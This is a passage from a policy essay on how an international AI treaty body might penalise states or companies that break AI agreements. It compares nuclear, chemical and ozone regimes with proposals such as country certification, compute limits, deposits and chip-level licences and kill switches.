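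Treaties can also require a state to accept inspections after it leaves the inspecting agency. North Korea left the IAEA but remained in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 2003, so its safeguards agreement still bound it. The country severely restricted inspectors, but some stayed to monitor its main nuclear site until the end of 2002.

A state that stays in the treaty may still retaliate by restricting inspectors. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, and within days Iran ended its voluntary cooperation with inspections that went beyond its basic safeguards agreement. The loss of access in 2025 is less clear evidence, because Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board found it in non-compliance, and the United States bombed nuclear sites later that month. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*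 reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed facilities since. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The attacks explain much of the breakdown, but Iran still has a legal duty to account for its uranium.

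The risk of losing access is greatest when inspectors have good access and a penalty would give the government an excuse to end it. The risk is smaller when the government is already keeping them out, as Assad's did. A treaty body can reduce the risk by penalising refusal of access and by restoring benefits in stages as inspectors return. If fear of losing access always prevented penalties, any government could protect itself by threatening to expel inspectors.

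Strong penalties can also punish governments that lack the money, staff or equipment to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* notes criticism that some countries have not enforced CITES or passed the laws to implement it. Cutting off a poor country's wildlife exports may deprive it of income it needs to enforce the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol is a good model because its members usually try help and warnings before penalties. At the November 2025 meeting, they took no further action against Libya, which had returned to compliance, and asked Mali for corrected data or a plan. They cautioned Tajikistan and Zambia and gave both until 31 March 2026 to respond, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). States can also report their own breaches before anyone accuses them. Israel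 did so in 2025, and the Implementation Committee asked it for a plan without recommending a penalty, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*.

North Korea is a harder case. By 2020 the Multilateral Fund had approved about $23.6 million to help it comply, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*. Any further help had to respect UN sanctions, which restrict shipments of machinery to the country, so it may have lacked some of the equipment it needed to replace HCFCs. But it didn't need imported machinery to explain its figures or submit a new plan, and it had not done either after repeated requests.

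## What an AI treaty body could impose by itself

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement in force appears to let an international body penalise a state. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI law, identifies only one international instrument that creates binding duties, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It binds only those who ratify it, and had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives no date on which it took effect for the EU.

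Even once in force, the convention would do little to police dangerous AI development. Its parties will meet at conferences to discuss how it works and help settle disputes, but they cannot fine or suspend anyone. The convention also does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can inspect a data centre or penalise a government.

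National evaluators are mostly in the same position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's, the European AI Office, could act on its findings. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026, but they do not appear to have done so.

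The powers of an AI treaty body exist only in proposals so far. Any serious agreement would need the United States and China. Catastrophic AI risk was at the top of the agenda for a planned meeting between their presidents, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported the same month that each country sees the other as the problem.

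### Certificates for countries

An early proposal relied on trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had written agreed safety standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would supervise the companies, but a country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor them.

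The organisation would find the violation and decide whether to certify the country, but other governments would have to impose the penalties. They would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling it specialised chips.

In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt these trade bans to receive a certificate itself. Governments usually have to organise a joint effort to punish a violator, but here the punishment would go ahead unless they acted together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that if one large market left, others might follow.

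They did not settle who would run the organisation. One of their suggestions was to reserve board seats for countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give both countries more influence over decisions about their own certificates.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has published a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations used. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require prior approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.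 Owners of more than a small number of AI chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

The enforcement clauses draw heavily on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member could raise a concern about another, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days (the Convention allows ten). If the explanation was inadequate, the case would go to an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China.

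If this Council found that a state had violated the treaty, it could require more monitoring of the state, restrict its AI activities, or make it surrender AI hardware. The Council could also call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. But every such decision needs consensus, and nothing in the draft excludes the accused state from the vote, so China or the United States could block a finding against itself. The draft also sets no deadline for a ruling, so a case that starts within hours could remain open indefinitely.

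Challenge inspections have the same flaw. The AI body's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, whereas an inspection by the OPCW goes ahead unless the OPCW's Council votes to stop it. After approval, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

Before a violation, the veto would block training instead of penalties. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve in writing every declared training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and either side could refuse. The treaty's technical staff could also order a pause if they saw worrying capabilities. The United States could therefore stop a declared Chinese training run more easily than it could get a penalty for a secret one.

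States would carry out the harshest measures themselves. A government with "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, although only as a last resort. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus, so a member that had attacked the wrong site could veto the finding against it.

### Proposals from 2026

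In work published in 2026, leverage over states mostly comes from outside a treaty body. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes two possibilities from the existing literature. Violations could lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, as under many other treaties, or signatories could hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and stop it by withholding them. Finke expects that without such keys, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

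*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten "trade throttling" to get China to agree to a mutual slowdown. This pressure would come from the US government before any treaty body existed to apply it.

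*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small security processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had been doing or block prohibited work. The states in the agreement would update the processor's rules together.

| Proposal | Who finds a violation | Who decides | Cost to the violator | Who carries it out |
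|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | International auditors | The organisation that issues certificates | Lost AI sales and chip supplies | Member states, through their trade laws |
| Scher and colleagues | Member states and the treaty's technical staff | The United States and China, by consensus | More monitoring, lost hardware, sanctions or attack | Mostly member states |
| Aarne and Petrie | Security processors, inspectors and intelligence agencies | States that jointly approve the rules | Chips that block prohibited work, or retaliation | The hardware, or member states |
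| Finke, assuming no shared keys | Left open | Other signatories | Damaged reputation, perhaps sanctions | Other states |

### Publishing a finding and suspending votes

A treaty body could publish a finding without help from its members if it had independent investigators, secure funding and the right to release a report without their consent. Scher and colleagues would give their technical body part of this power by letting its Director-General share test results with the public if this might reduce the risk of human extinction. A member of the Executive Council could veto the decision only before the information was released.

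The United States and China could both withstand bad publicity, as Russia did after Salisbury. A finding against either would hurt more if it led customers, investors or allied governments to act. It could also deter the staff and suppliers that a secret project needs. But a government that expected a decisive military advantage from superintelligence would be very unlikely to stop because of a critical report.

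Suspending votes would take few resources, but it would work badly in a body led by two powers. If the Executive Council in the draft superintelligence treaty suspended China, the United States would be its only member. China would have no reason to accept the Council's decisions and would probably leave. Smaller states would lose little from a suspension, because the draft gives them no vote on the Council.

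### Shared computing, certificates and deposits

A treaty body could withhold computing power or AI models only if its members had given it some. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a shared pool of 10,000 chips would cost more than $300 million, not including buildings and electricity.

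If the body cut off access to its pool of chips, a university or a small government could lose a great deal, but the United States and China would lose very little. The pool would hold about one in every 2,000 of the world's advanced AI chips, based on an estimate of 20.2 million cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

Certificates could affect far more chips because a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Two South Korean companies and one American company make the high-speed memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If their governments agreed, these companies could refuse to supply any buyer without a certificate.

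Those governments already use this power for their own purposes. China already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so threatening to withhold them would add no pressure. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 the United States let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and that by December it had approved a more capable chip. A treaty body would gain influence over China only if members first let China buy more through the certificate system and could then withdraw that access.

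It is unclear how much China would mind losing American chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China did not want them. In September 2025 China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. The repeated instruction suggests that some companies did want the chips. But their government was preparing to do without them, so the penalty would weaken over time.

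The United States is also vulnerable in theory, because its chip designers depend on factories and machines abroad. But Taiwan relies on American military support and would be very reluctant to cut the United States off. Denying American companies a certificate to sell AI services would be a more realistic threat, because they want customers in Europe and Asia and would lose revenue if several large markets excluded them. But software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft or a crate of chips, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge.

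A treaty body could penalise violators by taking deposits, without asking anyone to adopt sanctions. Each member, or each large AI company, would pay into an account in a neutral country and lose the money if independent arbitrators confirmed that it had violated the treaty. To deter a member or company that had a one in four chance of being caught and losing its deposit, the deposit would have to exceed four times the expected gain from the violation.

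The EU has tried something similar with government budgets. Under rules from 2011, it could demand a deposit worth 0.2 per cent of national output from a euro-area government that ignored warnings about its finances. The other governments could block this only by a qualified majority, and the government concerned had no vote. But making penalties easier to approve did not remove the political pressure to waive them, and in 2016 the EU set the fines for Spain's and Portugal's excessive deficits at zero.

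Deposits would work better for companies than for great powers. A company can weigh the loss of several billion dollars against the profit from a new model. For the United States or China, that sum would be small compared with the possible military value of superintelligence, and either could refuse to replace a deposit it had lost.

### Limits built into chips

Technical limits could affect the United States and China directly, because they would restrict the computers those countries already own. Four of the eight agreement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, which shut chips down. Three include licences stored on the chip, which work without a constant internet connection.

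A chip's licence could expire every 30 days, say. Without a new code from the treaty body, the chip would then stop or run only approved tasks. The body could therefore penalise an offender by withholding the next code, without needing soldiers or a vote on sanctions. An offender whose licence had just been renewed could keep using the chip for almost 30 days. Shorter licences would work faster, but they would also do more harm if a technical fault or political deadlock stopped the renewals.

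Both countries would need to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and that a chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. International staff would watch production, track chips and test random samples. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. That may deter large-scale tampering, but a thief might need only one compromised chip to extract a powerful model.

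The chips already in use are a bigger problem, because many have no suitable security processor and replacing millions would take years. A country with its own chip factories could also make chips without the locks and gradually escape the system. The United States depends on foreign factories for its best chips, while China is working to rely on its own, so the system would not constrain the two countries equally.

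Even if the locks worked perfectly, there would still be the question of who should control them. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's monitored computers. Each country would then fear that a hacker or a hostile order could shut down its computers when it most needed them. If a treaty body controlled the switches instead, a rival would be less able to use them for unrelated purposes, but one break-in could affect both countries. Neither is likely to accept a switch that could also disable its military or hospitals, so the locks would have to cover only large AI training facilities.

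### What 12 months would mean

The OPCW suspended Syria's rights about 12 months after its first report naming Syria. AI would advance a long way in that time. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time.

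Twelve months contain 3.33 doublings, which multiply task length by about 10 (2<sup>3.33</sup>). Public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held, models could handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the end of a twelve-month case that began then. The table applies the same calculation to other periods.

| Period | Length | Growth in time horizon |
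|---|---|---|
| Accused state's explanation under the draft by Scher and colleagues | 5 days | 1.03 times |
| Emergency change to that treaty's limits | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| OPCW deadline for Syria | 90 days | 1.8 times |
| Notice to withdraw, as Finke recommends | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| OPCW report to suspension | 12 months | 10 times |

These figures describe AI companies competing openly, mostly on software tasks. A secret project with fewer chips and researchers would probably progress more slowly, and a working treaty should slow the whole field. A time horizon ten times longer does not mean ten times the danger. Still, a year is longer than the gap between the leading countries. Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best Chinese open model about three months behind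 the best public closed ones.

A single illegal training run could be over much sooner. An H100 chip performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would reach the ban's threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 23 days, and 10,000 would reach it in just over two. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot a facility with about 10,000 such chips but may miss smaller sites. A hidden site could therefore finish training before investigators found it.

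The limit on training would also become less effective during a long dispute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Unless the treaty also slowed research, a cluster too small to be dangerous when the case began might be dangerous by the time it ended.

### Acting before a final ruling

These timings are a reason to use interim measures, which take effect before a case is settled. Inspectors could pause a training run, seal a group of chips or keep someone at a site at all times. Scher and colleagues propose powering off hardware whenever inspectors cannot verify how its owner is using it. They would also let the Director-General tighten some limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change.

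Mistakes would be expensive because an idle data centre loses money every hour. A government could also make a false accusation to delay a competitor. An interim measure should therefore cover only the suspect facility, expire soon and require some evidence. The body could compensate the owner if the accusation proved wrong.

Automatic triggers would save more time. For example, refusing inspectors entry for more than 24 hours could stop the renewal of chip licences without a vote. It is easier to establish that an agreed inspection was missed than to establish the purpose of a training run, and the accused could end the penalty by letting the inspectors in. A trigger tied to a disputed technical judgment, such as whether a model was close to superintelligence, would be much riskier.

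Voting rules determine who benefits from a deadlock. If every member must agree to impose a penalty, a single ally of the accused can block it. A single opponent can likewise prolong a penalty that stays in force until every member agrees to lift it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues from the nuclear case that AI governance should prevent powerful actors from shielding themselves.

An AI treaty could remedy this by taking away the accused's vote. It would then need other voting members or a panel of independent experts, because in a council of two the accuser would be the only judge. The United States and China might still reject a rule that let outsiders shut down their data centres. They might accept one that excluded the accused from votes on short, reversible measures but kept its veto over permanent ones. This would give inspectors a few weeks, which could be enough to stop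 a training run.

### Where chemical weapons are a poor guide

A chemical attack leaves victims, contaminated soil and often pieces of a weapon. In Syria, investigators usually knew where an attack had taken place and had to work out who was responsible. A secret AI training run may injure nobody and leave no visible sign outside the building. Investigators would have to trace it through electricity use, chip purchases and the people who worked on it.

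Once inspectors find the building, though, identifying the culprit may be easier than it was in Syria. A data centre has an owner, a power supply and staff, and unlike a helicopter it stays in place. Finding it is the hard part. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had located the facilities for only 15 per cent of all the chips. Hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips had no known owner, which is enough to fill many hidden sites.

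Remote work can still complicate attribution. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in another operates chips in a third. They propose making each state responsible for what happens within its own jurisdiction. That closes a loophole, but a government that never knew about the work would not deserve the same penalty as one that ordered it.

Companies do most frontier AI development, so the violator may well be a company. That would make some penalties easier to impose, because a company needs revenue, customers and chips, and a regulator can fine it or withdraw its licence. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an international body usually has to act through the company's government, which may also be the company's customer or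 protector.

If the treaty body punished a state for every breach by one of its companies, a government that discovered a secret training run might hide it to avoid losing its own certificate. A better rule would penalise the company first, and the state only if it had helped, refused inspectors or failed to stop the project. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires its members to enforce the ban at home.

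Intent is also harder to prove, because a hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same chips. Chlorine has civilian uses too, but its use in a bomb reveals the purpose. Scher and colleagues avoid having to prove intent by presuming that unauthorised AI development above their limits is meant to create superintelligence. A numerical limit is easier to apply than a test of intent, but it would treat a careless researcher and a secret military programme alike until somebody examined the facts.

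The greatest difference may be that a penalty cannot undo an AI violation. Inspectors can watch Syria destroy a bomb and count what remains, but they cannot easily prove that a laboratory has deleted every copy of a trained model. If a single superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, as Scher and colleagues believe, a penalty imposed after training would have failed in its main purpose.

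### The case for leaving penalties to states

Governments already control most of what a violator would be hurt by losing, including access to chips, markets and finance. They can also act without waiting for an international finding, as they did after the Salisbury attack. A treaty body would have to get similar powers from the governments it was supposed to restrain, and the two most important governments could refuse to grant them.

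An agreement might not need a strong body if each country wanted the other to comply and was ready to resume development if the other did not. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. In that case, losing the other's restraint would itself be a penalty for breaking the agreement. A smaller organisation could collect declarations, inspect sites and share its evidence, leaving each government to decide how to respond.

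This is a strong case for an agreement between two powers that can watch each other closely. The case is weaker if one side fears the other has already cheated, because resuming the race would punish the violator by recreating the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. Smaller countries would face the same danger but could not make a comparable threat.

States also let other interests influence penalties. The American chip sales to China show that a security restriction can become part of a commercial bargain. A government might ignore a violation to protect a trade deal, or exaggerate one to help its own companies. An independent finding would make it harder to present a commercial decision as a safety judgment, though it would not prevent such decisions.

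If all penalties were left to states, a government that thought a rival was close to superintelligence might also see few options between a diplomatic complaint and an attack on a data centre. A body that could refuse permission for a training run or suspend chip licences for 30 days would give it another option. The two governments would then have a few weeks to examine the evidence before either had to decide whether to use force. States would still have to decide on broad sanctions, and inspectors could not force a nuclear power to comply.
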